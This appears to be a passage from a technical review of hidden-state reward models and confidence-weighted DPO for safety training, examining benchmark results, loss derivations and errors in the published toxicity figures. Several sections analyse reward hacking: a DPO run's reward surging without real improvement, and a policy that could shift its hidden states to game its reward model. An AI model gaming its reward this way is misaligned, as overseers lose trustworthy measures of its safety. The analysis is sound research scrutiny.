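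High pair accuracy can also come from an error in the test. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) withdrew an earlier result of 95.2% for a network that compares two replies using their hidden states. The test had always put the preferred reply first, and the network had learned to favour the first reply. When the order was reversed, accuracy dropped to 19.2%. Scoring every pair in both orders and averaging the scores gives an accuracy of 64.7%. A separate probe in the earlier version had reached 84.5% partly because examples from the same pair appeared in both the training and test data.

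Reward models that score each answer separately, such as SWIFT, SparseRM and the hybrid model, can't have this bias towards one position. A listwise ranker might, so its developer should test it with the candidates shuffled.

### Selecting from the policy's own samples

Hidden-state reward models get their best results on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. Guo and colleagues compared SWIFT with six published reward models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using three policies and pools of 4, 16 and 64 answers. On the MATH dataset of competition problems, SWIFT chose a correct answer 57.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.9% for the best published model. On a set of questions about code, the figures were 71.7% and 62.4%.

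SWIFT had an advantage because the researchers trained it on each policy's own answers to problems from each dataset. The fairest comparison is with EurusRM-7B, one of the six baselines, which they also fine-tuned on these answers. SWIFT still did better, but in some cases by much less. It scored 89.0% against 88.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 80.8% against 77.8% on a test of common sense. The researchers had limited computing resources, so they fine-tuned EurusRM with a small LoRA. Full fine-tuning might have closed more of the gap.

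Choosing answers with the published reward models sometimes lowered accuracy. On AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, a single answer from Ministral 8B was correct 56.6% of the time. When the original EurusRM chose among 4 answers, accuracy fell to 48.4%, and when it chose among 64, accuracy fell to 27.2%. This fits Huang, Block and colleagues' warning about large pools. With SWIFT, accuracy rose from 75.2% with 4 answers to 78.0% with 64. A full reward model can therefore be the worse choice if its training data didn't resemble the answers it has to score.

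Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward model more closely by training both on the same policy's answers. With Llama 3.1 8B and ten candidate answers per problem, the listwise Language Ranker chose a correct answer for 46.3% of MATH problems, while a LoRA reward model built on the same Llama model did so for 45.1%. With Qwen2.5 32B, the full reward model was slightly better at coding and function calling, and the ranker was slightly better at mathematics. On the coding task, the ranker took 44 seconds to train on a GPU, and the Llama reward model took 24 minutes.

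A difference of about one point in either direction is best treated as a tie. The Llama reward model's accuracy on MATH varied from 41.2% to 45.1% across eight training settings, so more tuning could plausibly change which model scores higher. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the ranker improves on the first sampled answer by more than 20 points, but they sampled at a high temperature, and only 25.1% of first answers were correct. Beam search, a standard way of finding a high-probability answer, scored 40.3% without a reward model.

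Selection from real samples is less impressive in safety. When Safety Representation Ranking chose among answers that Qwen and Mistral models gave under jailbreak attacks, the average share of safe choices rose from 68.5% to 73.3% on HarmBench, from 65.3% to 76.7% on SORRY-Bench and from 24.6% to 39.0% on JailbreakBench. The gain for Qwen on HarmBench was less than one percentage point. The paper doesn't compare these choices with those of a full reward model. It also doesn't report how often the candidates included a safe answer, so the results don't show whether the ranker or the candidates limited the gain.

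Choosing the "safest" of ten answers to MATH problems barely changed Qwen's accuracy, which was between 68.5% and 69.1%, compared with 68.7% by default. This result doesn't address over-refusal, because maths problems give a model no reason to refuse.

Feng and colleagues used reward models to choose among a Pythia policy's answers to 100 SafeRLHF questions, then had GPT-4 compare the chosen answers. Adding LEGEND's margins to two of the reward models raised their win rate by 7 to 14 points over the same models without margins, especially when they chose from pools of 128 or 256 answers. LEGEND's margins led margins from three trained reward models by 3 points, or about three questions.

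LEGEND sometimes lost when choosing from pools of 32 or 64 answers. The researchers found that its reward model had chosen harmless but irrelevant answers, while GPT-4 preferred more relevant but potentially harmful ones. A general judge's win rate therefore reflects both safety and relevance, and a policy trained with this reward model could learn to avoid the question.

### Training a policy with the reward

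Of these five designs, only SparseRM has been used to train a policy. Feng and colleagues left out reinforcement learning because it was resource-intensive and hard to get to converge. The two rankers and SWIFT are for choosing among answers at inference time.

Liu and colleagues ran five rounds of DPO. In each round the policy wrote two answers to each prompt, one meant to be good and one meant to be bad, and SparseRM discarded pairs in which it scored the second higher. The researchers then measured how often the trained policy gave a higher log-probability to the safer answer in held-out SafeRLHF pairs. Gemma 2 9B did so for 78.1% of pairs with no filtering, 79.3% with the best of the four full reward models and 79.9% with SparseRM. On red-teaming prompts, one of the full reward models was best, with 61.2% against SparseRM's 60.4%.

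Accuracy on pairs may be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in training. DenseRM ordered SafeRLHF pairs slightly more accurately than SparseRM (94.7% against 94.4%), but filtering with it produced a slightly worse policy (78.7% against 79.9%). The same was true on red-teaming pairs. With 1,000 test pairs, the SafeRLHF differences amount to 3 pairs for the reward models and 12 for the policies, so they only hint that the ranking can reverse. They do show that reward models with nearly equal accuracy can produce policies that score differently.

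Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the policy's answers differ from the reward model's training answers, and that the selected directions are less sensitive to the difference. As evidence, they show that the two sets of answers have more similar vectors after projection onto these directions. But similarity can rise because the directions resemble one another. For example, the vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8. Projecting them onto the directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) gives (1, 1.3) and (1, 0.7), which have a similarity of 0.95, and removes most of what distinguishes them. A better test would be to label a few hundred of the policy's own pairs for safety and measure both reward models' accuracy on them.

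The policy test is also limited because it doesn't examine any answers the trained policy writes. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that ranking accuracy can keep rising while the quality of a policy's writing falls, so 79.9% can't be interpreted as a safety rate. Deng and colleagues did judge the trained policy's own answers, so their experiment, despite its gaps, is the most direct evidence on whether a hidden-state reward can train a safer model.

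### What hidden states hold about reward, and where

To choose among answers to one prompt, a reward model needs information about the answers themselves, but a probe can seem to have it after learning only which prompts are difficult. Guo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's averaged hidden states to predict whether its solutions to MATH problems were correct. Accuracy was about 80% at every layer. The model solves a little under half of these problems in one attempt, so always guessing "incorrect" would be right slightly over 50% of the time. A classifier that detected only hard problems would also beat that baseline, but it couldn't help choose between two solutions to the same problem.

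Hidden states contain information about difficulty. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether it would answer correctly. The predictions were moderately accurate. Predictions from the hidden state at the end of the answer were better, and the rate at which a correct attempt scored above an incorrect one was usually more than 80%.

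The training method can remove this shortcut. *HSRM* (2026) trains a hidden-state reward model only on comparisons between correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, and skips problems whose sampled solutions are all correct or all wrong. Deng and colleagues' pairwise loss has a similar effect, because both answers in a pair have the same prompt. SWIFT's loss doesn't, because it uses a separate label for each solution, but SWIFT's best-of-N results show that it learned something about the solutions too.

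Human preference is harder to predict from hidden states than correctness is. Kirin tested preference prediction on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using hidden states from Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that passes each token through the same layers four times. A linear probe trained on 32,000 pairs chose the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, and a small nonlinear network did so 64.9% of the time. Always choosing the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time, so the probe wasn't relying on length alone. Feng and colleagues' full reward models reached 69% to 75% on harmlessness comparisons from the same collection, but the models and pairs differ too much to attribute the gap to hidden states.

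The nonlinear network's higher accuracy suggests that a linear reward can miss some of the information in the hidden states. Kirin found no clear benefit from giving the network both replies at once, with a gain of 0.7 points (95% interval 0 to 1.4). That is mildly encouraging for methods that score each reply separately, as Deng and colleagues' does.

The studies differ on which layers are best. Safety Representation Ranking takes its vectors from about a quarter of the way up the model, Language Ranker from about 60% of the way up, and SparseRM from roughly halfway to three quarters of the way up. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) finds that similarity between deep-layer states tracks both preference labels and reward differences.

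Direct comparisons between layers found modest differences, except at the lowest layers. Language Ranker's accuracy on MATH with Llama was 41.2% using the layer a tenth of the way up the model, 46.3% using the layer 60% of the way up, and 44.9% using the last layer. SWIFT averaged 74.5% over three mathematics datasets with four layers from the upper half of the model, and 74.6% with all layers. These comparisons cover only mathematics, but if the same holds for safety, one well-chosen layer would do nearly as well as the hybrid model's 32 layers.

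Within a layer, the information may occupy very few of the hidden state's entries. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou discarded more than 99% of the entries in early layers of a 14B Qwen model and still predicted correctness about as well. In a 7B version, setting the most important 1% of entries to zero in one of layers 2 to 5 cut accuracy on a set of MATH problems from 75.2% to 20.3% on average, while zeroing random entries had almost no effect. The damage was largely specific to reasoning, since accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points.

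The researchers present this as preliminary, partly because the chosen entries may overlap with unusually large ones. The massive activations described earlier make that a serious possibility, and deleting one could disrupt a model whether or not it represents reward. The experiments also concern correct reasoning, so they don't show that a few entries carry information about safety.

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses probes to measure how well full reward models represent six dimensions of preference. Running the same probes on a policy and on a full reward model trained from it would show how much preference information the extra training adds. None of the comparisons above measures this directly.

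### Costs and results side by side

The table lists the main results by type of test. "Full" baselines are reward models built on a whole language model.

| Design and test | Policy or base model | Trained for the reward | Baseline | Result, with baseline second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety tests** | | | | |
| LEGEND, held-out SafeRLHF pairs | Llama 2 7B annotator | Full reward model, 0.4–7B | Same models without margins | 2.3 points higher on average |
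| LEGEND, best of 128 or 256 | Pythia 6B | Full reward model, 2.8B or 4B | Same models without margins | Win rate 7–14 points higher |
| Safety Representation Ranking, held-out pairs | Three 7B models | Under 5M weights | GPT-2 reward model | 88–90% v. 45–62% |
| Safety Representation Ranking, selection under attack | Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | Under 5M weights | First answer, no reward model | 39–77% safe v. 25–68% |
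| SparseRM, held-out SafeRLHF pairs | Gemma 2 9B | About 0.13M weights | Four full models with LoRA | 94.4%, above most baselines |
| SparseRM, trained policy on SafeRLHF pairs | Gemma 2 9B | About 0.13M weights | Best of the four full models | 79.9% v. 79.3% |
| **General tests** | | | | |
| Language Ranker, best of 10 on MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30M weights | Full Llama model with LoRA | 46.3% v. 45.1% |
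| Language Ranker, best of 10 on coding | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.36M weights | Full Qwen model with LoRA | 74.2% v. 75.9% |
| SWIFT, best of 4–64 on MATH | Three models, 3–8B | 0.18–0.30M weights | Best of six published models | 57.5% v. 52.9% |
| SWIFT, best of 4–64 on GSM8K | Three models, 3–8B | 0.18–0.30M weights | EurusRM-7B, fine-tuned | 89.0% v. 88.4% |

Only comparisons within a row are reliable. SparseRM's 94.4% on SafeRLHF is not directly comparable with the 70.9% that Feng and colleagues' Llama 2 reward model reached with LEGEND's margins, because the base models differ and the pairs may differ in difficulty. Telling a refusal from full instructions is much easier than ranking two harmful answers. Safety Representation Ranking's pair accuracy is not comparable with either figure, because keywords determined its labels.

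The two MATH results can't be compared either, even for the same policy. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer was correct 47.2% of the time in SWIFT's test and 25.1% in Language Ranker's. SWIFT raised this to 59.4% by choosing from 16 answers, and Language Ranker raised it to 46.3% by choosing from 10. SparseRM's 79.9% for a trained policy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, so it can't be compared with Deng and colleagues' toxicity rates, which measure how often answers are unsafe.

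## Training the policy with preference confidence

In Deng and colleagues' method, the hybrid reward model arranges the policy's sampled answers into pairs, then sets a new target for each pair whenever that pair comes up in training. The second step distinguishes the method from ordinary DPO on pairs ranked by a reward model.

### The training loop

With the reward model already fitted to PKU-SafeRLHF, the procedure runs as follows.

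1. Sample $N$ answers from the policy for each safety-related prompt.
2. Score the answers with the hybrid reward model and arrange them into pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$.
3. Take a batch of four pairs and run both answers in each pair through the current policy, keeping their log-probabilities and the final token's hidden state at every layer.
4. Score both answers from these hidden states and convert the two scores into a preference confidence, $\gamma$.
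5. Update the policy with one step of conservative DPO (cDPO) towards $\gamma$.
6. Update the reward model on the same batch, then return to step 3 with the next batch.

The first two steps happen once. Step 4 adds very little computation, because DPO already runs both answers through the policy to get their log-probabilities.

The paper gives $N$ only for the online DPO baseline, where it is eight, and the method probably uses the same number. The paper also doesn't specify how it pairs the answers, which affects how much re-ranking can happen. If the rewards of eight answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best and worst are 2.8 apart on average, while neighbours in the ranking are about 0.4 apart. Pairing the best with the worst gives a clear contrast, but the order will seldom change later. Neighbours could easily change order, but many of these pairs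 will hold two safe answers or two unsafe ones.

The confidence in step 4 is the Bradley-Terry formula with an added scaling factor $\alpha$:

$$\gamma = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[R(h_c) - R(h_r)]\big).$$

A larger $\alpha$ turns the same difference in reward into a confidence nearer to certainty.

### Conservative DPO

The loss in step 5 comes from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, who had also worked on the original DPO paper. The note deals with wrong labels. These are common: *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise in 20% to 40% of preference labels, whether people or language models had supplied them. Mitchell supposed that each label was wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, and gave that much weight to the reversed pair:

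$$\mathcal{L}^{\varepsilon} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_r, y_c).$$

Replacing labels treated as certain with probabilities in this way is called label smoothing. The loss is now standard enough that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, documents code for it. That code uses one value of $\varepsilon$ for all pairs.

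Deng and colleagues use $\varepsilon$ to reflect how strongly the target policy would prefer one answer to the other, rather than the chance that an annotator made a mistake. They calculate a separate value for each pair, recalculate it on every pass, and allow it to exceed one half, so it can reverse a pair's label. Mitchell's version can only weaken a label.

### Where the gradient vanishes

Let $m$ be the log-ratio gap, which measures how far training has moved the policy towards the preferred answer compared with the rejected one:

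$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}.$$

The policy's implied preference for $y_c$ is then $\hat p = \sigma(\beta m)$. Giving the pair's recorded order a weight of $\gamma$ and the reverse order a weight of $1-\gamma$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\gamma \log \sigma(\beta m) - (1-\gamma)\log \sigma(-\beta m).$$

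The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, so

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm} = -\gamma\beta(1-\hat p) + (1-\gamma)\beta\hat p = \beta(\hat p - \gamma).$$

The gradient with respect to the policy's weights is this number multiplied by $\nabla\log\pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_r \mid x)$, the direction that favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. (Deng and colleagues omit the factor $\beta$, which affects the size of the step but not where the gradient vanishes.) Training therefore widens the gap while the implied preference is below the confidence and narrows it if the policy overshoots. The gradient is zero when the two are equal, which happens at

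$$m^* = \frac{\alpha\,[R(h_c) - R(h_r)]}{\beta}.$$

Ordinary DPO has a target confidence of 1, so it keeps widening the gap between the answers whatever the value of $\beta$, and the penalty for leaving the reference policy loses much of its effect. With a confidence below 1, doubling $\beta$ halves the target gap. This target equals the optimal policy's gap under the KL-penalised objective when the reward is $\alpha R$, so the policy learns how much better one answer is, as well as which is better. If the confidence falls below one half, the target gap $m^*$ is negative and training favours the answer originally labelled as rejected.

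*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a loss similar to cDPO's, which has the same target gap but minimises the squared difference between the implicit and explicit reward gaps. The two losses behave differently when the reward model is very confident. Suppose the target for $\beta m$ is 6 and it has reached 4. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to $\beta m$ is still a third of its starting size, because it is proportional to the remaining distance. The gradient of cDPO has shrunk to 3% of its starting size, since $\hat p$ is 0.982 and $\gamma$ is 0.998. In a short run, cDPO will therefore learn moderate gaps much more accurately than large ones.

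Either loss can transfer to the policy only the information in the reward model. The journal version, *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, acknowledges that the approach needs a reliable reward model, which still has to be learned from noisy preference data. It therefore proposes training the policy against a family of plausible reward models and maximising the worst-case improvement. The hybrid reward model lacks this protection, although one could build a similar family with little compute by fitting several sets of classifiers to different samples of the stored vectors.

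The gradient formula also treats $\gamma$ as constant within each step. But $\gamma$ depends on the policy's hidden states, which depend on the weights being trained. If gradients pass through $\gamma$, the policy can lower its loss by changing its hidden states so that the reward model gives the higher score to whichever answer the policy already favours. An implementation should prevent this, usually by detaching $\gamma$ from the computation before the policy update.

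### A reward gap of 0.8

The first version of the preprint gives $\alpha$ as 7.5, and the revised version gives it as 1. Both give $\beta$ as 1.5. The fake-ID pair from the first section shows how much the change in $\alpha$ matters. The reference policy made the instructions 7.4 times as likely as the refusal. Suppose the reward model scores the refusal 0.8 higher than the instructions.

| Scaling factor | Preference confidence | Target log-ratio gap | Result if training reaches the target |
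|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.53 nats | Instructions still 4.3 times as likely |
| 7.5 | 0.998 | 4 nats | Refusal 7.4 times as likely |

Only the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ affects the target gap, so a scaling factor of 7.5 with $\beta$ at 1.5 sets the same target as a factor of 1 with $\beta$ at 0.2. The method in the first version can reverse a fairly strong initial preference for a harmful answer, but with the revised value, the same reward gap barely moves the policy. The initial pull on this pair, $\beta(\gamma - 0.5)$, also differs. With $\beta$ at 1.5, it is 0.29 for the smaller factor and 0.75 for the larger, and ordinary DPO would apply almost exactly the larger pull.

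With the larger factor, cDPO also loses most of its ability to distinguish pairs. When $\alpha$ is 1, reward gaps of 0.8 and 1.6 give confidences of 0.69 and 0.83. When $\alpha$ is 7.5, both confidences are above 0.997, so training treats both pairs as nearly certain. Anyone reproducing the results should run both values, since neither version shows how safety varies with $\alpha$.

Neither a scaling factor of 1 nor one of 7.5 makes the confidence a reliable estimate of how often annotators would agree. Because of the margin used in fitting, answers that annotators prefer 75% of the time get a confidence of 86% with a factor of 1, and more than 99.999% with 7.5. A factor of about 0.62 would give 75%. A developer can choose the factor by minimising the ordinary reward-model loss on human-labelled pairs not used in fitting.

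The other published settings are a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of four. Two comparisons by Deng and colleagues help show what the confidence adds. Ordinary DPO on pairs built with the hybrid reward came within about 1.5 percentage points of cDPO's average toxicity on Llama 2 7B, so most of the improvement over DPO on the public dataset may come from the new pairs. Replacing the changing confidence with a fixed one tended to produce more partial refusals on XSTest. The researchers suggest that a fixed confidence introduces noise that makes the policy's answers more ambiguous, which is plausible because a single value is too low for clear pairs and too high for doubtful ones.

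### Which answer gets the larger weight

Deng and colleagues are inconsistent about how the confidence enters the loss. In the method section, they set the flip probability $\varepsilon$ equal to $\gamma$, but in the section on convergence, they replace $1-\varepsilon$ with $\gamma$. Only the second fits their aim, because $\varepsilon$ is the weight on the *reversed* pair in Mitchell's loss, so setting it to $\gamma$ trains the policy towards $1-\gamma$.

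For the fake-ID pair, this mistake would change the target preference for the refusal from 0.69 to 0.31. With the larger scaling factor, the target would be 0.002, and training would raise the likelihood of the instructions relative to the refusal to about 55 times its starting value. Training would most strongly discourage the answers that the reward model was most confident were safer.

The experiments almost certainly used the correct version, because average toxicity fell after cDPO in all three models trained from ordinary starting points. The code would show which version was used, but the repository named in the revised preprint, Fioraz1001/RBRM, doesn't appear to be publicly available. Anyone using PyTorch's version of the loss would need to set the smoothing parameter to $1-\gamma$, because its code also puts that parameter on the reversed pair. They would also need to change the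 code to accept a different value for each pair.

Training on a single pair with a confidence of 0.9 can catch the error before a full run. The implied preference should settle near 0.9. If it settles near 0.1, the weights are swapped.

### Updating the reward model on its own rankings

Step 6 is meant to counter representation drift. In this step, Deng and colleagues train the reward model on each batch with the ordinary loss, $-\log\sigma(R(h_c) - R(h_r))$, without the margin. The first fit used human labels, but these labels come from the reward model's own earlier ranking, so they add no information about which answers are safe.

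They can still make the reward model more confident. Suppose it scores the two responses in many pairs 0.8 apart, which corresponds to 69% confidence, and that this confidence is accurate, so 31% of these pairs are in the wrong order. The loss treats every label as certain and pushes the gap up in all of them. If the gap grows to 3, the confidence rises to 95%, but 31% of the pairs are still in the wrong order. The policy then trains towards 95% on the wrongly ordered pairs too. If this continues, $\gamma$ approaches 1 everywhere and cDPO turns into ordinary DPO. The hybrid reward model has enough weights for this to happen.

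There is still a reasonable case for the update. The labels date from before training, when the classifiers still matched the policy's hidden states. Training on these labels teaches the reward model to reproduce its original ranking from the new hidden states, which may keep it from degrading. But this also works against re-ranking. In the first batch, no pair can have a confidence below one half, because the same reward model has just ranked the answers using the same policy. A pair can be reversed later only if changes in the hidden states outweigh updates that keep reinforcing the original order. The paper doesn't report how many pairs were ever reversed. If almost none were, the method adjusted how strongly the policy learned from each pair but did little re-ranking.

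An earlier method avoids some of this circularity by checking the policy's confidence against human labels. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, group pairs by how confident the policy's implied preference is, then set $\varepsilon$ for each group to the fraction of pairs where that preference disagrees with the human label. If the policy disagrees with the label on 30 of 100 pairs that it orders with about 80% confidence, $\varepsilon$ for that group is 0.3, rather than the 0.2 that its confidence implies. The count uses probabilities that training already computes. They keep $\varepsilon$ below one half, so it can reduce a pair's influence but not reverse its order.

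That design weakens the policy's preferences. If annotators prefer an answer 75% of the time, Huang, Sharma and Mao prove that the policy settles at a preference of 62.5%, because the human labels already reflect the disagreement and smoothing counts it a second time. Deng and colleagues' method avoids this by replacing the noisy label with the confidence instead of smoothing it. On general writing tasks with models of 7 and 15 billion parameters, Huang, Sharma and Mao report competitive results against DPO with a fixed smoothing parameter, but they didn't test safety.

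A developer could check the hybrid reward model in a similar way without giving up re-ranking. They can run a few human-labelled pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF through the current policy and update the classifiers on those instead of on the training batch. This adds one forward pass for each answer and no new sampling. The labels would then stay independent of the reward model, and its scores on the policy's own answers could change. This wouldn't correct every error, because the human-labelled answers may differ from the policy's own, but the reward model would no longer be updated on its own first guesses.

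### Reading the training curves

Deng and colleagues plot reward and loss during training for their method and for ordinary DPO. It is not entirely clear what the reward curves measure. The method section lists reward accuracies as the quantities to monitor, while the caption refers to the formulas for implicit reward and preference confidence, apparently in the wrong order. The axis runs from 0.5 to 1, which suits an accuracy or a probability but not a raw reward. The curve for the hybrid reward more likely shows a probability, because the hybrid reward's accuracy on pairs that it had ranked itself should start near 100%, leaving no room for the gradual rise that the researchers describe.

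Under cDPO, the hybrid reward and the policy's implicit reward both rise gradually. The researchers conclude that the preference used for sampling stays stable and that the policy comes to match it. The curves suggest that the policy is following its target, but the hybrid reward could also rise because the reward model is becoming more confident in its own labels. Repeating the run with a frozen reward model would help distinguish these explanations, as would measuring the updated reward model's confidence and accuracy on held-out human-labelled pairs.

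In the ordinary DPO run, by contrast, the reward rises sharply after about 1,000 steps and stays high, while the loss falls sharply and then fluctuates. The researchers interpret this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing the intended task better.

The curves alone can't establish that. When optimisation succeeds, ordinary DPO produces a high implied preference and a loss near zero, whether or not the answers improve. The loss under cDPO can't fall as far. For a pair with a confidence of 0.69, it starts at 0.693 and can't go below 0.619. cDPO therefore produces a smoother and higher loss curve by construction, and the curve would look much the same if the confidences were wrong.

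Memorisation could also explain the sudden jump, but the paper doesn't give the number of steps in an epoch, so this is hard to judge. At four pairs per batch, 1,000 steps cover 4,000 pairs. If the training set was about that size, the jump came as the model started to see the same pairs a second time. Memorisation is a poor explanation if the run used all 83,400 entries in PKU-SafeRLHF, because the model was then less than 5% of the way through its first pass. The small batches may account for much of the volatility, because a single badly ordered pair makes up a quarter of its batch.

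The answers still may not have improved along with the reward. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that the DPO loss also follows from an optimisation problem that restrains the policy only on the answers in the dataset, leaving its other answers free to change. It then proves that likelihood displacement is to be expected under that problem's optimal policy, so the reward gap can grow sharply while the model writes neither answer in the pair. cDPO limits the size of the gap, but it has no term to stop the probabilities of both answers from falling together.

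A developer could find out what happened by saving the policy just before and just after the surge and comparing how toxic the two versions' answers to new harmful prompts are. Lower toxicity after the surge would mean the model was still learning something useful, while flat or higher toxicity would mean the reward had risen without making the model safer. Accuracy on held-out pairs would help to identify memorisation, which should raise the reward on training pairs much more than on new ones. The only published evidence on the outcome is that the DPO-trained Llama 2 7B was slightly less toxic on average than the model after SFT alone. That makes a serious collapse in safety unlikely, but it doesn't show whether training past the surge helped or harmed.

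## Judging the safety gained and the computation spent

On Llama 2 7B, Deng and colleagues' method lowers average toxicity from ordinary DPO's 25.7% to 21.4%, about halfway to online DPO's 17.1%. According to the abstract of the published version, the method reduces computation about 300-fold. That figure depends on counting the computation for sampling very differently for the two methods. If each sampled answer is counted as taking the same amount of computation in both, the saving is about threefold.

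### The prompts and the judges

Deng and colleagues test each trained policy on harmful prompts from Do-Not-Answer, Anthropic's red-team collection and the base set of Salad-Bench. The red-team collection holds 38,961 dialogues in which people tried to draw harmful output from language models. Salad-Bench has about 21,000 test questions in 66 categories, some taken from public benchmarks and others generated by language models.

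Two classifiers mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3, also labels the type of harm. MD-Judge is a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on question-answer pairs, including some with attacks added to the question. It comes from the same paper as Salad-Bench, so it is not fully independent of that benchmark. Three collections and two classifiers give six toxicity rates per model, and the main figure is their average.

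The classifiers often disagree. On Salad-Bench, MD-Judge marks 68.3% of the untrained Llama 2 7B's answers as unsafe, while Llama Guard 2 marks 35.2%. On Do-Not-Answer, MD-Judge marks fewer than Llama Guard 2, 22.2% against 31.9%. In one published example, the 7B model was asked for insults aimed at someone with many children and replied that such a person is irresponsible, reckless and selfish. Llama Guard 2 rated the answer safe and MD-Judge rated it unsafe.

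Neither rate accounts for severity. When asked how to get a fake ID, the untrained 13B model replied that it didn't know, but that you would need a social security number, an address and possibly a birth certificate. Both classifiers marked this reply as unsafe, so it counts as much as full instructions would.

The paper doesn't give the number of test prompts from each collection, so the margins of error are unknown. With 1,000 prompts per collection, the difference between two rates near 25% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points on one collection and about 2 on the average of three. These margins don't include chance differences between training runs, and the researchers report only one result per model and method. Repeating runs is feasible at this scale. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama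 model on preferences, reports the mean and standard deviation of three runs for every configuration.

### Toxicity after training

The table gives average toxicity in per cent. Two of the Qwen2.5 figures differ from the published averages, for reasons explained below.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Deng and colleagues' method | Online DPO | Share of the gap from DPO to online DPO closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
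| Llama 2 7B | 28.0 | 25.7 | 21.4 | 17.1 | About half |
| Llama 2 13B | 25.0 | 25.7 | 24.6 | 22.6 | About a third |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6 (published as 22.4) | 10.8 | 7.2 (published as 5.9) | 4.8 | 60% |

The result for Llama 2 7B is the clearest. The method does better than DPO in five of the six tests, and the average difference of 4.3 points is probably too large to come from the choice of prompts alone. But SFT accounts for much of the safety gained. The whole procedure lowers the model's toxicity by 19.7 points, from 41.1% before any training, and 13.1 of those points come from SFT.

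With the 13B model, the method's average toxicity was only 1.1 points lower than DPO's and 0.4 points lower than SFT's alone. The method did worse than DPO on the red-team prompts, where toxicity was 24.6% against DPO's 20.4% according to Llama Guard 2, and 46.4% against 39.1% according to MD-Judge. Better results on Do-Not-Answer and Salad-Bench slightly outweighed these. The researchers conclude that the approach scales effectively to larger models, but a one-point gain from a single run is weak support for that, especially as the 13B reward model also did badly in best-of-N selection.

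Averaging the two classifiers also hides a disagreement about which method is best. Averaging the three collections separately for each classifier gives these rates, in per cent:

| Model and classifier | DPO | Deng and colleagues' method | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Llama Guard 2 | 24.3 | 19.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, MD-Judge | 27.3 | 23.7 | 24.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, Llama Guard 2 | 22.5 | 18.2 | 19.6 |
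| Llama 2 13B, MD-Judge | 28.9 | 31.1 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Llama Guard 2 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MD-Judge | 13.2 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

By Llama Guard 2's scores, online DPO makes Llama 2 7B far safer than re-ranking does, and re-ranking closes only about a third of the gap. By MD-Judge's scores, re-ranking is slightly better than online DPO. For the 13B model, re-ranking is better than online DPO by Llama Guard 2's scores but worse than ordinary DPO by MD-Judge's. "Half the gap" is therefore an average of two quite different results. A few hundred human labels on the answers the two classifiers score differently would show which classifier is more accurate.

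Online DPO is better described as a strong comparison than as the method's theoretical upper bound, which is what the researchers call it. The theory doesn't rule out an individual training run beating online DPO, and re-ranking does beat it on Salad-Bench in one test for each Llama model.

The Qwen results also cast doubt on whether policy-data mismatch was the main problem. Compared with SFT, DPO on the public PKU-SafeRLHF pairs cut toxicity by 15 points on Qwen2.5 but by about 2 points on Llama 2 7B. If mismatch were the main problem, Llama 2 should have benefited more, because Alpaca-tuned Llama models wrote the answers in those pairs. The models differ in too many ways for this to refute the mismatch account, but the Qwen result shows that answers from another model family can make good training data.

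### Errors in the published figures

The method's six Qwen2.5 scores average 7.2%, not the published 5.9%. Its two Salad-Bench scores, 5.9% and 11.6%, are the same as ordinary DPO's. DPO's scores match their published average, so the more likely error is that someone copied its Salad-Bench scores into the method's row.

If the researchers calculated the 5.9% average from the correct scores before the copying, the method's Salad-Bench rates would average about 4.8%, slightly below online DPO's 5.0%. But 5.9 is also the first of the two duplicated scores, so the average may be a copying mistake too. The method closes about 80% of the gap if 5.9% is right and 60% if 7.2% is. Only 7.2% agrees with the published scores. On those scores, the whole improvement over DPO comes from the red-team prompts, and the method is slightly worse than DPO on Do-Not-Answer.

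The published average for Qwen2.5 after SFT is also wrong. The six scores average 25.6%, not 22.4%, which comes from leaving out one score of 19.4% and still dividing by six. With the correct average, SFT barely changed Qwen2.5's toxicity, which was 26.1% before training.

A separate table of training methods for Llama 2 7B uses a baseline of 34.8%, which doesn't describe any actual model. It combines the SFT model's scores on Do-Not-Answer and Salad-Bench with the untrained model's scores on the red-team prompts. This makes some of the alternatives look more effective than they were. IPO, KTO and SimPO averaged between 28.2% and 29.6% on the public data, which is better than the baseline but worse than the 28.0% from SFT alone.

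### How much the confidence weighting adds

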